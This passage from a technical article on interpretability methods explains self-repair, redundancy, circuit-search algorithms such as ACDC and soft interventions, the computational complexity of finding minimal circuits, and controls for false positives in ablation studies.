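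Wang and colleagues therefore tried a sample of sets on their IOI circuit. The circuit and the model stayed close for random sets and for whole classes of heads. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible. The gap in logit difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something that random sampling had not revealed. The sets that revealed it mixed heads from several classes with no obvious pattern.

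They also checked that each head in the circuit has an effect. For most heads, they showed this by first removing the other heads of the same class.

### Self-repair

A behaviour can survive the loss of one unit in a redundant group even if the others only do their usual work. Sometimes, though, later units change their output after an intervention and make up for what is missing, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues found this when they removed all the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5% because eight backup heads compensated. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to both names or to the wrong one.

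*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues measured how much a layer matters in two ways: by its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, and by the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. On 1,209 factual prompts, the fall was usually smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of their usual input.

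Removing a layer can understate its effect because later layers compensate in two ways. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 began to contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the removal. For middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would appear to have an effect of only about 0.3.

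### How much do single heads recover?

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit and its replacement has none. If replacing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

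Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still lowered the logit a little on average. It also varied widely from token to token for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, no single correction factor would turn the scores from a sweep into the heads' direct effects.

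Part of the cause is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length just before the model computes the logits. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else changes, the change in the logit is

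Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

In an invented example, the logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's effect, although no later head or neuron reacted to the removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

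The choice of replacement activation matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, substituting an activation from other text shrank the divisor on 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Substituting the mean shrank it on 99% of them, and substituting zero shrank it on all of them. Zero-ablating a head that was helping could even raise the correct logit.

Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier units contribute. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of it. In Llama-7B, the strongest one made up for at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But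 different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

Rushing and Nanda don't think self-repair ruins the search for circuits. Units' effects differ so much in size that an important head usually stays near the top of the list even if it loses a large fraction of its score. Units near the cut-off could be missed, especially if self-repair hides more of the effect for some kinds of head than for others. They informally observed that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to be repaired. If so, a sweep would favour these over heads that have backups.

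### Redundancy, backup and released opposition

An unexpectedly small effect can therefore have three causes, which the table compares using an invented example. In each row, unit A contributes +3 to the output and a later unit B contributes the amount shown. In the redundant case, the model passes on at most 3 in total.

| Case | B before | B after A is removed | Output before | Output after | Output after, with B held fixed |
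|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | +3 | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Backup | 0 | +2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Released opposition | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A sweep measures A's effect as 0 under redundancy and 1 under backup or released opposition. Holding B at its original value while removing A raises the measured effect to the full 3 for backup and released opposition, but it stays at 0 for redundancy. B's contribution before the intervention then distinguishes backup from released opposition.

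*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is released opposition: later units already oppose the earlier one in the normal model, in a fixed way, and removing the earlier unit ends that opposition. This explanation doesn't require a special mechanism for coping with damage, which the model would never encounter in normal use. The study tested the idea in four instruction-tuned models and on the IOI circuit.

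This kind of opposition is common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer tended to partly reverse what the one before it added.

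Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer added something in the same direction as what was missing, most strongly in the early layers. Because the response changed almost linearly over the whole range, one fixed reaction could produce both the normal opposition and what looks like backup. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that a separate self-repair mechanism may be involved.

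GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between neighbouring layers, so it can't explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

Backup and released opposition can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more in total, while the heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. When the study removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads, the backup heads did not compensate, so losing that input isn't enough to trigger them.

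### What the remedies still miss

The simplest remedy is to sweep in both directions, which roughly doubles the number of runs. This finds the inputs of simple AND and OR gates, but it misses a group of three units when any two of them are enough to produce the behaviour. It also doesn't show whether a small effect under noising comes from redundancy or from self-repair.

Measuring direct effects avoids self-repair, because the researcher holds every later unit at its original value. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding the divisor in layer normalisation fixed, avoiding zero ablation, and using path patching. But direct effects leave out everything a unit does through later units. In the Chinchilla model, removing early layers did a lot of damage, although these layers had almost no direct effect. A direct effect can also overstate a unit's importance if later units normally cancel most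 of it. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the usual way of calculating direct effects becomes less reliable further from the output, which would explain why researchers have found compensating units only in late layers.

Of these remedies, only removing several units together can reveal redundancy of any kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how neuroscientists used the same approach on a brain region that helps mice prepare a movement. When they briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

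Choosing which units to remove together is difficult. The heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs, and removing some of those pairs would still miss most of the effect of the "an" group. Wang and colleagues kept the number of tests small by removing the heads they had already found and sweeping again. This works for backups of known heads, but if every member of a redundant group scores zero, the researcher has nothing to remove first. Larger removals also push the model further from its normal states, so some units that appear important may matter only in the damaged model.

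## How are groups of units and their connections searched?

A sweep over single units misses redundant ones, so researchers also look for groups of units that matter together. They can't test every group, because N units form 2^N groups, or about 2 × 10^43 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Limiting the group size doesn't help enough, because there are still almost 8 × 10^14 ways to choose ten of the heads. At a thousand runs per second, testing them all on one pair of prompts would take about 24,000 years.

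Practical methods test only a tiny fraction of the possible groups. Vig and colleagues used top-k selection, which takes the k units with the largest individual effects, and greedy selection, which adds one unit at a time and retests all the remaining units after each addition. A learned mask gives every unit a weight between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights together.

To choose 153 of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium, top-k selection needs 384 tests per sentence and greedy selection needs 47,124. The number of runs needed to learn a mask depends on how long the training lasts, not on the number of units.

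### Do the effects of two units add up?

Top-k selection works well if the effect of a group is close to the sum of its members' separate effects. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, tested this on pairs of units in GPT-2 small. For units i and j they calculated

departure from additivity = I(i and j together) − I(i) − I(j)

where I is the effect of patching, measured as the relative change in Vig and colleagues' gender-bias ratio.

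For pairs of attention heads in layers 6, 8 and 9, Yan and colleagues found departures between about −0.0004 and 0.005. These are small compared with the effect of the best single head in the model, which was 0.105 on the same sentences. For pairs of whole MLP layers, on sentences such as "The nurse said that", the departures ranged from about −37 to 11.

As with Vig and colleagues' neurons, the metric could account for some of this, because changes that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. If one layer multiplies the ratio by 5 and another by 0.2, their separate effects are 4 and −0.8, which add up to 3.2. Patching both leaves the ratio unchanged, so the joint effect is 0, which differs from the sum by −3.2. The result shows that separate scores predict joint effects on this metric poorly, but it doesn't show that the layers interact.

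### Learning which units to patch

An ordinary patch either replaces a unit's output or leaves it alone. Yan and colleagues use a soft intervention, which mixes the two outputs:

mixed output = (1 − m) × the unit's own output + m × its counterfactual output

The weight m is 0 for no intervention and 1 for a full patch. The search goes as follows:

1. Set the weight of every unit to 0.5.
2. Run a batch of counterfactual prompts and save the units' outputs.
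3. Run the matching clean prompts, mixing each unit's output according to its weight.
4. Calculate the loss, which is 1/(1 + effect) + λ₁ Σ m + λ₂ Σ m(1 − m).
5. Run one backward pass to get the gradient for every weight, and move each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping it between 0 and 1.
6. After each pass through the data, count the units with a weight above 0.5. Stop if there are few enough. Otherwise raise λ₁ and λ₂ and continue.

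The first term of the loss falls as the effect grows. Yan and colleagues don't use the effect itself because it has no upper limit and can produce enormous gradients. The second term keeps the group small by penalising every weight above zero. The third term is largest when a weight is 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1, so it pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.001, for example, the two penalties together push weights above 0.55 towards 1 and those below it towards 0, unless the unit's influence on the first term is stronger. An earlier method without the third term left more weights at intermediate values, so rounding them to 0 or 1 could change the result.

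The table shows the effects of the groups that each method found in GPT-2 medium. The 44 test sentences were like "The technician told the customer that she", and the counterfactual prompt used "he" instead.

| Method | 10% of heads | 20% of heads | 40% of heads | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random groups | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
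| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.237 | 357.3 |
| Soft intervention | 0.203 | 0.218 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

The soft intervention was 1.76 times as fast as top-k selection and 229 times as fast as greedy selection, and its groups had about 98% of the effect of the greedy ones. Top-k selection fell further behind as the groups grew. In Llama-3.2-1B, its effect dropped from 0.450 with the top 10% of heads to 0.366 with the top 40%.

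Which method is faster depends on the size of the model. Top-k selection was faster in GPT-2 small, but the soft intervention was about eight times as fast in GPT-2 XL. The soft intervention also needs suitable values for λ₁ and λ₂, which Yan and colleagues found by trying a grid of values. If the reported times cover a single run, trying just two settings on GPT-2 medium would take longer than top-k selection. For neurons this extra time doesn't matter, because top-k selection took 17 hours on GPT-2 medium and the soft intervention took about four minutes.

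The neuron results also show a problem with the goal of the search. In GPT-2 small, a group with at most 15% of the neurons had an effect of about 8,650. When Vig and colleagues patched all the neurons on the same sentences, the effect was only 112, though they counted a slightly different set of neurons. The smaller group can have a larger effect because the search leaves out units that lower the metric, which Yan and colleagues found to be about half of all units. Such a group shows how far patching can raise the metric. To find the units that account for the model's normal response to the change of word, the search would have to reward groups for matching the total effect rather than exceeding it.

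The results also depend on how the units are defined. When Yan and colleagues searched attention heads and single neurons together, the search returned almost only neurons. They then treated all the MLP neurons in a layer as one unit. With arithmetic prompts in LLaMA-13B, the search for ten units returned eight heads and two MLP layers.

### Intervening on a connection

A list of important units doesn't show which of them pass information to which. Every unit reads the sum of what all earlier units have written to the residual stream, so each unit connects to every unit in a later layer. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 32,923 connections in GPT-2 small when the queries, keys and values of each head have separate inputs. The number of possible sets of connections has more than 9,900 digits.

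Wang and colleagues tested such connections by path patching when they traced the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). The method works because the input to each unit is a sum, in which the researcher can swap one term and leave the others:

new input to B = B's clean input − A's clean output + A's counterfactual output

To test the connection from head A to head B:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save A's output.
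2. Run the clean prompt and save A's output and B's input.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give B the new input. All other units still receive A's clean output, and the units after B recompute as usual.

Suppose, with invented figures, that patching all of A lowers the logit difference by 3.0, patching only its connection to B lowers it by 2.6, and patching only its connection to C lowers it by 0.3. A then acts mostly through B. The researcher can also test a longer route, such as A to B to C, by letting only C receive B's altered output.

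### ACDC

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of time and judgement. Conmy and colleagues automated it with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which removes connections one after another by replacing each connection's value with the one it has on the counterfactual prompt.

1. Start with all the connections and choose a threshold τ.
2. Begin at the output and work backwards through the units, from the last layer to the first.
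3. At each unit, take the incoming connections one at a time. Remove the connection, keeping the connections from earlier steps removed as well, and measure the KL divergence from the original model's output.
4. Leave the connection out if

   D(circuit without it) − D(circuit with it) < τ

   where D is the KL divergence. Otherwise put it back.
5. When no units are left, the remaining connections are the circuit.

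If a unit loses all its outgoing connections, nothing it receives can affect the output, so its incoming connections go too.

ACDC is a greedy search of the kind that Chen and colleagues analysed, so it can keep one of two redundant units where a noising sweep would miss both. But ACDC tests each connection only once, so one it kept early may become unnecessary after later removals.

### Threshold, order and metric

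The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that has 1,377 connections and completes the documentation of Python functions.

| Threshold τ | Connections kept | KL divergence of the final circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 |

The final divergence was 66 times the threshold in the first run and about 13 times in the second, because the losses from more than a thousand removals added up. No rule gives the right threshold in advance, so researchers usually try several. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less closely.

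On IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 left nine heads, all in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. A threshold of about 0.004 left 443 connections, including some between the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. It also left many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. The nine-head run took eight minutes on one graphics processor, while some runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections took several hours.

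The order of the tests also significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024). At each unit, ACDC normally starts with connections from the latest layers, and within a layer it goes from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. For a task in which a small model continues a repeated sequence, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by going from the lowest-numbered head to the highest. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a reliable method shouldn't depend on it.

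Researchers can replace the KL divergence with another metric, but this may change which units ACDC can find. Removing the negative name movers raises the logit difference, so a search for the circuit with the highest logit difference always discards them. Conmy and colleagues did not recover them with this metric at any threshold. The result also depends on the value used to replace a connection. For the documentation task, with logit difference as the metric and τ = 0.067, ACDC kept 98 connections when it used counterfactual activations and 177 when it used zeros. The larger circuit was also less faithful, with a KL divergence of 3.35 compared with 0.67 for the smaller one.

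### Scoring or learning all the connections together

The gradient estimate for units also works for connections. The effect of removing the connection from A to B is approximately

(A's counterfactual output − A's clean output) · gradient of the metric with respect to B's input

As with units, three passes through the model are enough to score every connection, and the researcher keeps those with the largest scores. Syed, Rager and Conmy, who introduced this method in 2023, reported that it outperformed ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found the opposite with a version that averages the gradient over several steps. In models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits chosen by gradient kept 2% to 15% of the original model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%. This may be because the gradient method scores each connection with all the others in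 place, but the researcher then removes thousands together. The estimated scores may also have been poor.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) treats the search as an optimisation problem. Each connection gets a weight that mixes its clean and counterfactual values, as in the soft intervention, and training adjusts these weights to find a small set of connections that keeps the output close to the original. This avoids both ACDC's long series of separate tests and the errors of a single gradient estimate.

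A learned mask can also be flexible enough to bring the output closer to the target when there is no circuit to find. Conmy and colleagues ran several searches on a network with shuffled weights, which should have no circuit for the task. Masks over units still improved the match, especially when they replaced the removed units with zeros. A low KL divergence is therefore weak evidence for a learned circuit unless the same search does clearly worse on a shuffled network.

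### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any fast method could guarantee this, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. They studied MLPs, with single neurons as units. The table gives some of their results for circuits that only have to work on known inputs.

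| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at most k neurons that give the original output by themselves | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons to patch so that the output becomes that of another input | NP-complete |
| Count the circuits of limited size that give the original output | #P-complete |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron in it whose removal breaks it | Fast |

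A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem. An algorithm that quickly finds an answer in every case exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. #P-complete problems are at least as hard, so there is probably no quick way to tell whether a network has many working circuits or only a few.

The first problem becomes harder still if the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult. Adolfi and colleagues also found that, under standard assumptions, the difficulty remains when the network has few layers or small weights, or when the circuit is small. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, either.

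Checking that no group of up to k neurons from a given list changes the output is hard in general, but feasible if the list is short. Shilov and colleagues, for example, had six neurons, and so only 64 combinations to test.

The last problem in the table is fast to solve because it requires much less of the circuit. The circuit must work and contain one neuron that it can't lose, but most of its other neurons may be unnecessary. The full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, so if the researcher removes the neurons in a fixed order, the output must change at some point. The search removes the first half of the list and checks the output. If the output is still right, the search also removes part of the second half. If not, it puts some of the first half back. Each check halves the remaining range, so 144 units need about eight checks.

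Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to find circuits of this weaker kind, and that this explains why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts or stop working on new inputs. ACDC is fast by their definition, so it is unlikely to solve the harder problems in every case.

### What a worst-case result says about trained networks

These proofs show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm succeeds on every possible network. The search could still be easy in a particular trained network, because the hard cases may have a structure that training never produces. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could be easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often disagree or return unfaithful circuits.

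Two searches may disagree because the problem is hard, but also because they use different metrics or because the network contains several circuits that work equally well. The complexity results describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the network, so they don't rule out solving the problem for a network with a few dozen units. Programs for other NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, often solve large practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest converting circuit problems into problems of this kind.

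The proofs apply to transformers insofar as transformers contain MLPs. But they mostly require the circuit to give exactly the same output as the network, while researchers usually accept a close match. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing some error in the output makes the search easier.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) combines a search like ACDC with mathematical guarantees. It distinguishes four meanings of "minimal" and illustrates them with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network outputs the XOR of six units, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first unit equals x₂, the second and third equal x₁, the fourth and fifth equal x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth is always 0. Each pair of equal units cancels, so the output is x₂.

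| Kind | Condition for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit breaks it | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any unit or group of units breaks it | Units 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer units | Unit 1 |

Units 1, 2 and 3 show why testing single removals isn't enough. Removing unit 2 or unit 3 alone breaks the circuit, because the other one then adds an unwanted x₁. Removing both leaves unit 1, which works by itself. (Hadad and colleagues give the first five units as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but removing any one of those five breaks it, so that circuit is also locally minimal.)

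Their basic search goes through the units once and deletes each one if the circuit still works without it. A single pass over a network of 72 units takes 72 checks, but it may leave in a unit that later deletions make unnecessary. Repeating the pass until no single unit can be deleted gives a locally minimal circuit, but takes up to 2,628 checks.

A single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding units to a working circuit can never break it. This property, called monotonicity, fails in the toy network, where adding unit 2 to unit 1 gives the wrong output. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds under two conditions. First, the test of whether the circuit works must cover every input in a region and every set of values that the removed units could take there. Second, any combination of values that different units take on different inputs must itself be possible on some input.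 Real activations often don't meet the second condition, which resembles the box-shaped exception that Grant and colleagues described, in which patching never produces an abnormal state.

With monotonicity, one can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of units whose removal breaks the full network. Every working circuit must contain at least one unit from each such group. For example, if the groups are {A} and {B, C}, a working circuit needs A and either B or C, so it has at least two units. In a network with 31 neurons, they tested all 4,991 groups of up to three neurons. Some of the circuits found by the simple deletion search matched the resulting lower bound on size, so no smaller circuit could exist.

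### Checking a circuit on every input in a region

Researchers normally test a circuit on a sample of prompts or images, and it may fail on inputs between the ones they tried. Hadad and colleagues instead require that

|network's output on z − circuit's output on z| ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of x

where x is an image from the dataset. To check this, they join the full network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. They then give it to a verifier, a program that calculates limits on what a network can output over a whole range of inputs. The verifier can confirm that the difference never exceeds δ, find an input where it does, or run out of time. The deletion search removes a unit only if the verifier confirms that the circuit still works.

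A second version of the test keeps the circuit's input fixed and varies the removed units over every value they could take for inputs in the region. This avoids choosing whether to replace them with zero, the mean or values from one particular counterfactual.

The experiments used four small image networks, and the parts to remove were neurons or convolutional filters (units that detect one pattern across the whole image). The table compares the certified search with a search that tested the circuit on only three images at a time. Both searches removed units by setting their values to zero.

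| Network's task | Units | Units kept, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that passed the verifier | Units kept, certified search | Time, certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Photographs of objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

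The ordinary search took less than a second on each network, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits were guaranteed to pass because their search used the same test. On average, they had only about one to three more units.

The guarantee covers only small changes to the input and requires only a loose match between the circuit's output and the network's. For the digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.01, and the circuit's logit for the correct digit could differ from the network's by up to 2. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes to 0.05, the certified circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

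Each check in the certified search would take far longer in a model the size of GPT-2 small, because verification is NP-hard. Even in these small networks, between 1% and 5% of the final checks on the ordinary circuits ran out of time. The number of checks alone would not rule out searching the larger model. The certified search took roughly 20 to 40 seconds per unit in the small networks, and at 20 seconds each, one pass over the 36,864 MLP neurons of GPT-2 small would take about nine days.

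## Are the units found responsible for the behaviour, or do they only affect it?

A search reports a unit because changing it changes the output. This doesn't show that the unit does the work in question. Removing a laptop's battery stops a film, but the battery doesn't decode the video. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, from causal role, which is the operation a unit performs. A unit can score high for several reasons without being responsible for the behaviour:

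- It supports everything the model does, so changing it damages every behaviour.
- It relays a signal that other units produced.
- The value that replaces its activation disturbs later units, which then fail at their own work.
- The sample of prompts happened to favour it, which is likely for some units when a sweep makes thousands of measurements.

A relay is a false positive in a search for where the model stores a fact or a skill, but it belongs in an account of how the signal reaches the output.

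### Neurons that every task needs

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins a model's output. They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They chose the neurons as follows:

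1. Run the model on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and save every activation.
2. Add strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings, run the model again, and record how far each neuron's activation moves. Repeat this 100 times and rank the neurons by their average movement.
3. Set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until the perplexity is at least ten times its original value.

Only the last step intervenes on neurons, and it stops after a few, so the search is ranked rather than exhaustive.

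In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three neurons raised the perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.23 to about 22,400. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons raised it from 9.98 to about 6 × 10^21, the source of the paper's headline figure of 20 orders of magnitude. Across the 21 models, the number of neurons needed ranged from 3 to 45. In three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, accuracy fell to zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered factual questions, science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

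Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model, so they can't be counting MLP neurons in the sense used so far. Their figures imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B, but Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same architecture, has only 458,752 MLP neurons. Most of the critical neurons are in the last step of the MLP, which converts the result back to the size of the residual stream.

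One of their examples shows how such neurons could mislead a researcher. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical neuron set to zero, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three. A researcher who tested only this question might report that these three neurons store the capital of France.

A sweep over single neurons would probably not lead to this mistake. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing any one of the four critical neurons raised the perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. The mistake is more likely in searches over groups of units.

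The collapse may also depend on replacing the activations with zero. The ranking favours neurons with large activations, and later layers may need a large, steady value from them. Qin and colleagues repeated the test at three levels of numerical precision, got almost identical results, and concluded that the neurons are not just outliers in scale. The results rule out rounding errors as the cause, but zeroing a neuron with a large constant activation would do the same damage at any precision. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average would be a better test.

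Not every model seems to have such a small critical set. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found that masking four or five neurons ruined the output of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. InstructBLIP, a similar model, collapsed only after they masked between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object in the pictures. But they ranked neurons by activation in LLaVA and by activation multiplied by gradient in InstructBLIP, so some of the difference could come from the ranking method.

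### Three controls

Suppose a model gets 90% right on a task with names and 80% on arithmetic. The table shows invented results for three units.

| Unit | Names, unit ablated | Arithmetic, unit ablated | Names, unit patched from a matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports every task | 5% | 3% | 90% |
| Handles names | 50% | 80% | 52% |
| Chosen at random | 89% | 80% | 90% |

Ablation on the names task alone ranks the general unit first. Comparing it with random units makes this result look even more convincing. When Qin and colleagues made that comparison, zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons raised the perplexity only modestly. A random control instead shows whether the behaviour is so fragile that any damage of the same size would break it.

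Testing the network on an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, does expose the general unit, because accuracy collapses there too. The two tasks should be about equally hard, since the network may still do an easy task after damage that makes it fail a hard one.

Patching from a matched prompt also works, because it tests only units that respond to the difference between the prompts. It fails if the prompts also differ in something incidental, such as length, because units that respond to that difference will score high too.

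### Every transistor of a microprocessor

A unit can pass the unrelated-task control and still not be responsible for the behaviour. The clearest example comes from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied the methods of neuroscience to a computer chip that engineers already understand completely. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that reproduces the state of every transistor in the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Their three behaviours were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

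They forced each of 3,510 transistors to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

The published counts add up to 3,511 transistors. This is about as close as anyone has come to a complete sweep of a system whose workings are known, but it tested each transistor only in the "on" state, and the counts leave out another 1,018 transistors of a different type.

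The 1,560 transistors whose loss stops every game resemble the critical neurons of Qin and colleagues, and comparing the games is enough to show that they are not specific to one game. The 186 whose loss stops only one game are more troubling. Jonas and Kording joke that there may be "a Donkey Kong transistor", but call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding two digits, that are not specific to any game. We learn little about a transistor's function from knowing which game needs it to start, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the results would carry over to other games.

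They argue that they would have learned more from the sweep if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat one mathematical operation. Matched prompts serve the same purpose in a language model. They also think a better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

Neuroscientists disagreed about comparing brains to chips. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He said brains have far more redundancy than chips, respond differently to the same situation, and have no program separate from the hardware. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, added that a damaged chip either runs or crashes, while brain damage often changes behaviour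 subtly. Benster suggests setting the state of small circuits, watching their output, and working up from single gates to whole modules.

Language models resemble chips in that they give the same activations each time they process the same prompt, but they have redundancy, as brains do. Redundancy mainly makes a sweep miss units, so it does little to answer the worry about false positives. The crash-or-run objection is stronger, because most metrics for language models are graded and can distinguish a slight effect from a total failure.

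The most important difference between the chip and a language model is that the model has no separate program. The chip came out in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong, so nobody could have designed a transistor for that game, whereas training can give a unit a job in one particular behaviour. The chip therefore shows that a sweep can appear to find specialised units in a system that has none, but not that specialised units in a language model are illusions.

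### Where the signal is, and where to change it

Meng and colleagues used their sweep of GPT-2 XL, which they called causal tracing, to choose where to edit a model. Their editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, edits should work best at that layer.

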